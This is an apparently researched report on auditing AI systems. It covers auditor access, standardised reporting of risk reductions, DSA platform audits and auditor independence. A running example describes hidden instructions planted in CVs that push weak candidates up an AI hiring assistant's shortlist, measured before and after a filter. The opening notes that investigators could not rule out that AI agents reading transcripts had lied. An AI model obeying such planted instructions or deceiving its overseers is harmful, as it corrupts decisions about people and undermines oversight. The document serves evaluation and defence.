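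The investigators were short of time as well as data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that METR sometimes didn't notice for a while, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had lied. The investigators didn't have time to read some of the analyses they had ordered. OpenAI raised their processing limit tenfold and gave them about $400,000 of free computing. Without that help, access to the same transcripts would have been much less useful to an auditor.

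The investigation doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale. Six days is short even for AAL-1, but METR worked mostly from direct evidence, as an AAL-2 auditor would. If a report gave only a level, readers couldn't distinguish a detailed investigation of one incident from a less detailed assessment of a whole company.

### What access costs, and how to limit the damage

Companies have good reasons to limit what assessors can see. A leaked model could help criminals as well as competitors. An auditor who works for several developers may carry ideas from one to another, even without meaning to. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. The city must protect its applicants' medical histories and addresses. Anthropic says it shows some material to evaluators but not to the public because the material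 includes dangerous or commercially sensitive information.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need not add much to the risk of leaks, because developers already trust employees with the same secrets and competitors regularly try to hire those employees. This is a fair reply to a company that refuses all access, although each additional person who knows a secret could still leak it.

One remedy is to let auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the model. The interface needs careful design, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some results. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version of the model or data and then have the company run them on the real one. This would suit the city well. Its auditor could write the calculation using invented applicants, and the city could run it on the real records and return only the totals,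 much as Amsterdam did for the journalists who examined Smart Check. The city would still need to take care with very small groups, since a total for a group of one describes a single person.

For the most sensitive material, auditors can work on site in a secure room. International nuclear inspectors do this routinely, and METR worked on OpenAI's premises. This takes more travel and time, and using the company's machines may show the company which tests the auditor is running. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments where the company can't watch or influence the tests. Special hardware may eventually protect both sides. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested protected chips for this purpose, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

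A company can also show its most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, as in mergers, where a "clean team" sees confidential figures and takes no part in decisions those figures could distort. This limits leaks, but it partly defeats the purpose of auditing the whole company. If one specialist sees the filters, another the research servers and a third the incident reports, nobody may notice that a weakness in one makes another dangerous. At least one senior auditor should see everything, and if the company refuses, the auditors should disclose that in their report.

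Some companies will refuse access however good the protection is. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators quickly settle disputes over access, and that auditors treat a refusal without adequate reason as evidence against the company. If the supplier won't let the city's auditor test its claim that the assistant ignores age, she should report the claim as unsupported and explain why, instead of leaving it out.

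## How does standardised reporting let others confirm that a risk was reduced?

Most people who rely on an assessment never see the evidence behind it. The city's auditor may have had all the access she wanted, but the applicants, the city council and any other city thinking of buying the assistant will see only her report. If she writes that the supplier has "fixed the problem with hidden instructions", they can't check this unless the report also gives the failure rates before and after the repair, and the rate the city would accept.

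### From the risk to the person who accepted it

Suppose that a red team hides an instruction in each of 400 CVs from weak candidates. In 24 of the 400 trials, the assistant puts the candidate in its top twenty, which is as far as the officer reads. The supplier then adds a filter that removes text invisible to a human reader. The red team repeats the 400 trials, and only 4 candidates reach the top twenty. To confirm that the risk fell far enough, a reader needs eight pieces of information:

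| Link | Entry in the city's report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A hidden instruction lifts a weak candidate into the top twenty | Readers can't tell whether the test measures the right harm |
| Claimed mitigation | A filter that removes invisible text | Readers don't know what is supposed to have helped |
| Test before | 24 failures in 400 trials | There may have been only 4 failures all along |
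| Change made | The supplier turned on the filter and changed nothing else | Something else may explain the fall |
| Same test after | 4 failures in 400 trials, with the same grading rules | The second test may have been easier |
| Residual risk | About 1% of attempts still succeed | Readers may take "fixed" to mean that no attempt succeeds |
| Threshold | At most 0.5%, set before the test | The supplier can call any result acceptable |
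| Acceptance | The head of personnel, with date and reasons | Nobody has to answer for the remaining failures |

The fourth link is easy to neglect. If the underlying model's developer updated it in the same week, that update may have caused the fall, and the next one could reverse it. The red team can check this by running the new version with the filter switched off. The last link matters because the supplier can measure the remaining risk but has no authority to accept it for the city.

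The report should also state how many people the rate represents. If 120 of the city's 6,000 yearly applicants tried a hidden instruction, about seven would have reached the officer's list before the repair and about one afterwards, each displacing an honest candidate.

### What 400 trials can establish

Another 400 trials would probably give slightly different counts, so the report needs a range around each rate. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, works well when failures are rare. For an observed rate *p* in *n* trials, its limits are:

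[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. Before the repair, *p* is 0.06 and the interval runs from about 4.1% to 8.8%. After the repair, *p* is 0.01 and the interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%. The intervals don't overlap, so the risk from attacks like these fell. But the city's limit of 0.5% lies inside the second interval. The auditor can't confirm that the assistant meets the limit, because the true rate could be just under it or five times as high.

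Canada's AI safety institute recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations in AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by the international network of government institutes. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a range of 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 may be no better. (Overlap alone doesn't settle the matter, however. If 10 attacks had succeeded after the repair instead of 4, the intervals would overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference would still find a reduction too large to put down to chance.)

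How many trials would confirm the limit? The highest failure rate *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run, meaning *n* trials without a failure, is the solution of:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p* this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of 0.5% requires about 3/0.005 = 600 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the red team needs about 950 trials in total, with no other failures.

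A supplier with a good product might prefer an even longer test, because an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 600 trials. If the product is worse, the supplier might prefer to repeat the short test. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, a supplier that runs the 600 trials twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one run without failures to show the city. The report must therefore list every run, including the failed ones.

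These figures assume independent trials, so 400 CVs that share ten wordings would establish much less.

### Old tests and new ones

Like any retest, this one also needs attacks that the supplier hasn't seen, and the red team should run them on both versions of the assistant. The results might look like this:

| Attacks | Failures before the repair | Failures after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 400 original CVs | 24 | 4 |
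| 400 new CVs | 22 | 17 |

On the new CVs, the fall from 22 failures to 17 could easily be chance. The filter has mostly learned to stop attacks the supplier already knew, so a report that gave only the first row would be accurate but badly misleading. Testers also need to run the new attacks on the old version. Without that comparison, 17 failures after the repair would mean little, because the new attacks might be harder or easier than the old ones.

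The original attacks still allow a direct comparison, and they show whether a later update has brought back an old weakness. The report should also state whether the 4 remaining failures were among the first 24, because if they weren't, the filter has created a new problem.

The Canadian advice is to keep part of every test set secret and use it as a check on the published part. Developers can generate training material from whatever they have seen, so a small secret portion won't help much. Evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back.

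A repeated test can also miss a real change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of how well models solve problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format had probably reached their ceiling. The missed change here was an increase in a potentially dangerous ability, but a test at its ceiling can also miss a reduction.

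### What the reporting formats demand

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting any kind of AI evaluation. An audit card gives the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations. It also covers six topics: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the auditee chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result.

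*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower and more detailed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before drawing up its 28 questions about how developers report standardised tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The questions cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, the comparison with humans, and the interpretation of the results. For instance, developers must state which results would have changed their conclusion and how long they had to interpret the results before release.

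Under the Canadian advice, which is the most general, evaluators should share at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

| Information | Audit cards | STREAM | Canadian advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk or use in question | Yes | Yes, with the threat model | Yes |
| Safeguards active in the test | Yes, under access | Yes | As part of the system's settings |
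| Uncertainty | Under limitations | Error measures and number of runs | Confidence intervals |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Only how to interpret scores | Yes | No |
| Assessor's interests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same test before and after a repair | Only whether the assessor will repeat the test | No | No |
| Person who accepted the remaining risk | No | No | No |

A developer could therefore complete all three formats and still not show that it had reduced any risk. This is a minor fault in formats designed to describe a single evaluation, but a standard for mitigations would have to add the items in the last two rows.

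### How often published reports comply

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. Three gave details about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the auditee had chosen the auditors, and these details mostly concerned people hired to provide human comparison scores. None stated when its conclusions would become obsolete.

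Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025: o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including 8 that were fully met. No report met the other seven. Individual reports met fewer criteria than this combined count. The one on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the one on Gemini met at most 5 of 19.

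None of the three reports included a sample question or full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. Nor did any specify concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion, so an outsider can't tell how close the model came to a higher risk rating. The Gemini report also compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

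All three reports were published before STREAM, so these figures are a baseline and can't show whether the standard changed anything. Reed and colleagues also helped write STREAM, though they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before publishing. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Three ways to confirm a developer's claim

Even a complete report has to be checked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three ways to confirm a report's findings. In replication, an outsider reruns the developer's tests. In a methodology review, the reviewer examines whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. In a holistic review, the reviewer examines the reasoning that leads from the results to the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

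To replicate the city's result, a second team would need to rerun the 400 attacks with a nearly identical version of the assistant, the exact CVs and the grading rules. The team might not get the same count, because models can respond differently to the same input. Seven failures in 400 would be consistent with the supplier's four, but 25 would not. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, and the city's result is close to its limit.

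Replication repeats any flaw in the test's design, so a reviewer should also ask whether invisible text is the right attack to study, since a dishonest applicant could instead put an instruction in ordinary type on page nine. But reviewing the methodology this way can't reveal mistakes in how the supplier ran the test. The holistic review would reveal the error in claiming that a 1% failure rate satisfies a limit of 0.5%, but it relies on documents that may describe the intended filter instead of the one in use.

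All three start from the developer's own assessment. The Forum treats testing by different methods as a separate function, which it calls robustness, and holds that a conclusion is stronger when independent methods agree. The city should want both kinds of check, because an outsider who confirms every figure in the supplier's report may still learn nothing about attacks the supplier didn't consider. The Forum's members are themselves developers, which may explain why its account lets developers decide when and how deeply outsiders should check their work.

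### Large platforms as a test case

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has already produced several rounds of standardised audit reports. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These services, which include Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law covers subjects from complaint handling to the risks of recommendation algorithms. When the European Commission wrote the detailed rules, it expected the published reports to provide "a comparative basis for public scrutiny".

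Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the auditor gives each obligation a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor must state how large an error would have to be to matter, justify the size of each sample, and explain any failure to reach a conclusion. When a platform introduces a measure against the risks it poses to society, the auditor must also compare how the platform addressed those risks before and after the measure.

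If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor adds recommendations with a timetable. The platform has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may refuse a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The next annual audit can test whether the change worked. In principle, two years of reports would document almost every step from the initial risk to the residual risk.

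The regime now covers a general-purpose AI product. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT has until the end of December to comply with the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies a company, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about the end of 2027.

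### What the first rounds showed

In the second round of Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which is itself one of the auditors. A negative overall opinion is weaker evidence of poor compliance than it may seem, because failing one obligation is enough to produce it. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round. A platform with a 1% chance of failing each of them independently would still have an 83% chance of a negative overall opinion.

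The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative. The share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the first two rounds, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that a Commission official had already called the first round largely a success and said that many companies were correcting themselves.

But these percentages can't confirm that the platforms improved. The second round included four services that were not in the first. The percentages also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a negative conclusion is no longer counted if the next auditor declines to judge that obligation.

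X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society, even though the Commission was investigating the same subjects. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X refused to implement FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion on obligations under investigation. X gave reasons for its refusal, as the law requires, but outsiders still can't tell from the second audit whether X closed the gaps FTI had found.

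Auditors treated such cases differently. In 2025, X received no negative conclusions on individual obligations, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor had judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each judgement once for every obligation in the article, so one adverse finding could count several times.

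*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, auditing Facebook, skipped 14 provisions on the ground that the Commission might hold evidence EY hadn't seen. For its criteria, EY copied the text of the law or adopted Facebook's own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" decision on a complaint, even though a company has a good chance of meeting a threshold it sets itself.

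The reports also described little testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of notices about illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and found that the confirmation had been sent. If that was a single trial, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. One check of an automated process can be stronger evidence than that bound suggests, since software usually behaves the same way each time, but the report didn't disclose which interfaces or kinds of notice EY had tested. EY's report on YouTube disclaimed "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of its algorithms.

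Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most auditors had checked whether the platforms documented their risks and linked them to stated mitigations. Only the comparison of risks before and after a measure, which the Commission's rules require, would show whether the measure worked. For the duty to inform people promptly about decisions on their notices and how to challenge them, 43% of the second-round reports were negative, and KPMG saw "limited evidence of durable remediation".

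Some reports from the third round are now out. The clearest case in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) is Pornhub, which again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The format worked as it should here, because anyone can read both sides and see that the problem persists. TikTok's report is less helpful because it gives a count of videos labelled as AI-generated, 75.7 million, but leaves unclear how many such videos had no label. Scott and Jahangir point out that the documents don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

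### What a report may leave out

Some evidence that would let readers check a report would also help an attacker. The Canadian advice distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need every detail of a weakness, trusted bodies such as governments can see sensitive material under controls, and the public should get enough to understand the result. In the city's case, the supplier would receive the wording of the successful instructions, a regulator could read the full report, and applicants would see the counts.

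STREAM also has developers give any details they withhold from their public reports to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. This is much better than omitting the details without any check, but readers have to trust the third party, so the statement should specify what that party examined. For example, "We read all 400 CVs and agree with the grading of the 28 failures" is more useful than an assurance that the testing followed good practice.

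The DSA similarly provides full reports for the authorities and reports without confidential information for the public. Holznagel rightly argues that a power to redact the published report doesn't excuse an auditor from doing the whole audit. Similarly, the supplier can withhold the CVs and the workings of its filter while still disclosing the number of trials, the versions, the failures and the limit. The report should mark each redaction and give the reason for it. If a redaction removes a whole step in the evidence, the auditor should state that outsiders can't confirm that the risk was reduced.

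### Do templates reward form over substance?

Albert argues that even the more critical DSA audits risk reducing difficult social and technical problems to a checklist of documents and internal controls. The Canadian institute favours common formats but warns that rigid ones can encourage gaming. For example, when audit cards are scored, a report that admits it had no independent review, and justifies this, earns full marks for that item. That is sensible if the score measures candour, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a measure of quality. STREAM also grades the reporting, not the test itself.

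Templates also take time to fill in. An auditor with two weeks might spend three days on the template instead of attacking the assistant. Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reports could burden small organisations and urgent evaluations, and that a format can't guarantee true answers.

Without a required format, readers may not notice what a report leaves out. The public knows about Facebook's 72-hour definition because the DSA rules require platforms to give their internal benchmarks to the auditor, and EY included them in its report. Critics can now argue that 72 hours is too long.

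A standard template makes a claimed risk reduction easier to check if it requires test results. A supplier can describe its approach to testing without having run any tests. If the template requires the number of failures and trials before and after the mitigation, for both old and new attacks, the supplier has to run the tests or invent the figures, and an auditor can expose invented figures by repeating the trials. The DSA rules already require a comparison of this kind, but most first-round auditors still concentrated on procedures, so someone also needs the power to send back reports that contain only descriptions.

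## Do auditors report differently when they are independent?

An auditor can have full access and a good template and still be too lenient with the company she examines. If the supplier of the city's hiring assistant chooses and pays her, she has an incentive to report leniently. The best evidence that such incentives change what auditors report is a field experiment in Indian factories that cut false reports by about 80%. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI auditors, so the argument for their independence relies on evidence from other fields and a few disputed audits.

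### How a fee can bend a finding

A supplier can influence its auditor by approaching several firms and choosing the most accommodating, and by deciding whether to hire the same firm again the next year. It also negotiates the fee, and a fee too low to pay for proper tests makes a superficial audit almost certain. The supplier may also buy other services from the firm, such as legal or technical advice, which can earn the firm more than the audit does. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warns that the varied business interests of traditional audit firms could dilute ambitious methods for auditing algorithms.

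An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year can favor the client without committing fraud. She can report only the better of the two impact ratios from the earlier example, 0.90 instead of 0.60, and every figure in her report will still be correct.

Her reputation gives her a reason to resist, because buyers will stop trusting her reports if somebody exposes a lenient one. In purely financial terms, leniency pays if:

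(*r*₁ − *r*₂) × *V* > *q* × *L*

Here *r*₁ is the chance of keeping the client after a lenient report, *r*₂ the chance after a severe one, *V* the value of the client's future business, *q* the chance of exposure, and *L* the resulting loss. Suppose the client's future business is worth $300,000 and a severe report cuts the chance of keeping it from 90% to 40%. Leniency is then worth $150,000 in expected business. If exposure would cost the auditor $1.5 million, the auditor gains from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

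That chance is probably low for most AI audits, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. An auditor also has a reputation among potential clients, some of whom will want a lenient auditor. A reformer can make *r*₁ and *r*₂ equal by taking away the client's power to rehire, or raise *q* by having somebody repeat a sample of the tests, and the Indian experiment did both.

### The experiment in Gujarat

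Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results.

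In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different audit system for two years. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in two regions that were subject to the rule on audits by private firms. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

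In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (then about $900) from a central pool. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many of their auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings in the new system, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

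Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems:

| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
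| The same, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audit and re-check, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

In the old system, auditors reported 93% of particulate readings as within the limit, but 59% were above it in the re-checks. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without attracting attention. The new system greatly reduced this habit but did not end it.

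Some firms worked in both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants where the researchers had assigned it than at plants under the old system. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had less to fear from an honest report. The estimate also depends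 partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the new system changed reporting than that it reduced pollution.

### Independence or oversight?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants in the new system received all of them together. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors independent of the plants, the re-checks and accuracy bonus added oversight, and the fee was nearly twice what plants usually paid.

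Some evidence suggests that oversight had its own effect. When the bonus began, auditors in the new system reported pollution levels 0.26 standard deviations higher than before, although they were no more independent. In the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check, even though their clients still chose and paid them. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus and regard the second result as tentative.

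Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to work best together. Re-checks alone are a weak deterrent if plants can still choose their auditors, because auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or accept a bribe.

Many AI audits are harder to re-check than the audits in Gujarat, where a re-check meant measuring the same pollutant at the same place. A second auditor could recalculate the city's impact ratio almost as easily, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether the supplier manages its risks well. In that case, a bonus for agreement would reward auditors for guessing each other's opinions. Annual reassignment would also waste much of the time an auditor spends learning a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client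 takes a lot of work.

### Evidence from other fields

The best-known failure of an auditor with a conflict of interest is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, a US energy company that hid debts and inflated its profits before going bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Together these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had little reason to risk its reputation for them, but Enron mattered much more to the Houston office that handled its account. Andersen's concern for its reputation did not prevent the failure, and the loss of that reputation helped destroy the firm in 2002. One scandal can't show how often conflicts of interest corrupt audits, since other firms sold consulting to audit clients whose accounts were sound.

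Credit ratings allow a better comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

The case of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, is often cited alongside Enron but is weaker evidence that fees influence auditors. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body that PIP paid, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit beforehand, and never inspected the implants. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that the rules did not generally require certifiers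 to make unannounced visits or test devices, though certifiers had to act on signs of a problem. An assessor with no financial tie to PIP who followed the same routine might well have missed the fraud too.

An experiment on forensic experts isolates the effect of working for one side. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely offenders were to reoffend. All of them reviewed the same files, but some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert met a real attorney and scored four offenders in what seemed to be ordinary paid work, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

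The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a difference that large means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did. Not every expert showed the bias. It was clearer on the less standardised of the two scoring methods, which gives some support to narrow audit criteria, because they leave auditors less room to favour the client.

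Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with relevant training, many of them students, to assess a witness's credibility for the defence, the prosecution's side or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness. A structured method for weighing the evidence did not significantly reduce this. An audit standard that specifies how to organise evidence but lets auditors decide which findings to emphasise could have the same limitation.

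Experts may also choose sides before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and most of these would also work for the court. The eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for any of the three. Similarly, people who distrust AI companies may be keener than others to audit them. Random assignment stops a company from picking a friendly auditor, but it can't make the pool of auditors neutral.

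### Two disputed audits of hiring tools

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews and games. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit one use of its product, assessing early-career candidates. HireVue (2021) announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" and called the audited use representative.

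The quotation was accurate, but the auditors also wrote in ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. They accepted HireVue's word about which problems it had fixed. Critics accused HireVue of using the audit for publicity, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue replied that it had published the report, that its press release specified the scope, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. ORCAA did not examine the code or the training data, though HireVue said it had not limited access.

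There is no evidence that the fee influenced ORCAA's findings, and the auditor's report was open about the gaps. HireVue's summary was misleading mainly because it described the case as representative. The audit also led to the discovery that HireVue was sending some groups' video answers to human reviewers more often than others', largely because those candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring the short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in review rates. ORCAA did not report whether the affected candidates then did better.

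The second dispute concerns pymetrics, a startup that screens applicants with psychological games. The company paid Northeastern University $104,465 for an audit in 2020 under the university's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*. It could read the report 30 days before publication and have its fixes recorded in it, but it could not edit the text. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes further precautions. The money went to the university as a grant, the auditors received all of it before they delivered their findings, and they did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned. They also published the contract.

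The auditors found that pymetrics' code tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. They also disclosed that nothing in the software prevented an employee from releasing a model without the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

But the auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they did not feel qualified to judge. An employer could easily assume that "passed an independent audit" covers all of this. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the auditors stated that the company did not alter their methods or results. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power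 and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, use the case to argue that researchers need better ways to manage conflicts of interest than disclosing who funded them.

The precautions protected the answers better than they protected the choice of questions. A law can take some of that choice away from the company. New York's hiring-audit law, for example, requires comparisons of combined groups. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers an audit of pymetrics' product under that law.

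### Audit-washing

Critics call it "audit-washing" when a company uses an inadequate audit to make a problematic system look acceptable. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper by Goodman and Trehu for the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, includes the example of a privacy assessment that Google submitted to a US regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google in several cases during the same period. It measured the company against Google's own goals, so a more independent assessor using the same criterion might also have given it a good result.

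Auditors can be harsh on the companies that commission them, even though they have a conflict of interest. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil-rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, in 2020, was scathing and called some of Facebook's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy had a reputation among civil-rights groups to protect, which may have mattered more to her than Facebook's goodwill. But the company did not commit to every recommendation, and critics saw little progress afterwards. An honest audit does little good if the company can take credit for it and ignore the findings.

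### What is known about AI auditors

There appears to be no controlled study of whether AI auditors report differently when someone other than the auditee chooses or pays them. The available cases have more than one possible explanation. For example, X replaced an auditor that had criticised it, and the new auditor reached no conclusion on the same subjects. X may have switched to get a milder report, or the new auditor may sincerely have thought it should wait for the European Commission.

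Comparing published audits by paid and unpaid auditors would not settle the question either, because the two groups examine different companies. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear finding a problem their client can't fix, which would end its "plausible deniability". Companies that expect bad results may therefore never hire an auditor, while unpaid critics tend to examine systems they already suspect. Paid auditors could report fewer problems for this reason, even if all of them were honest.

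The evidence from other fields makes it likely that auditors' dependence on the companies they audit affects AI audits. The incentives are the same, and AI auditors often have more room for judgement than someone measuring pollution. But the 80% reduction in Gujarat is not an estimate for AI, because many auditors there had apparently not been taking all the readings, and the reform combined independence with oversight and better pay.

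### The case for working closely with companies

Defenders of cooperative audits argue that much of the expertise is inside the companies and that an auditor learns more from people who trust her. The pymetrics audit supports this argument. The company gave Wilson and colleagues its source code, eight of the programming notebooks its staff use to build models, and data from a completed project. Its employees spent a day explaining their work and later demonstrated how they release a model. An outsider playing the company's assessment games as an applicant could not have discovered that a model's release depended on a manual checklist.

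An uninvited auditor may get none of this and, according to The Markup, could break computer-access laws. She can still find important failures. Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, for example, showed racial and gender bias in Amazon's facial-recognition tool without the company's involvement.

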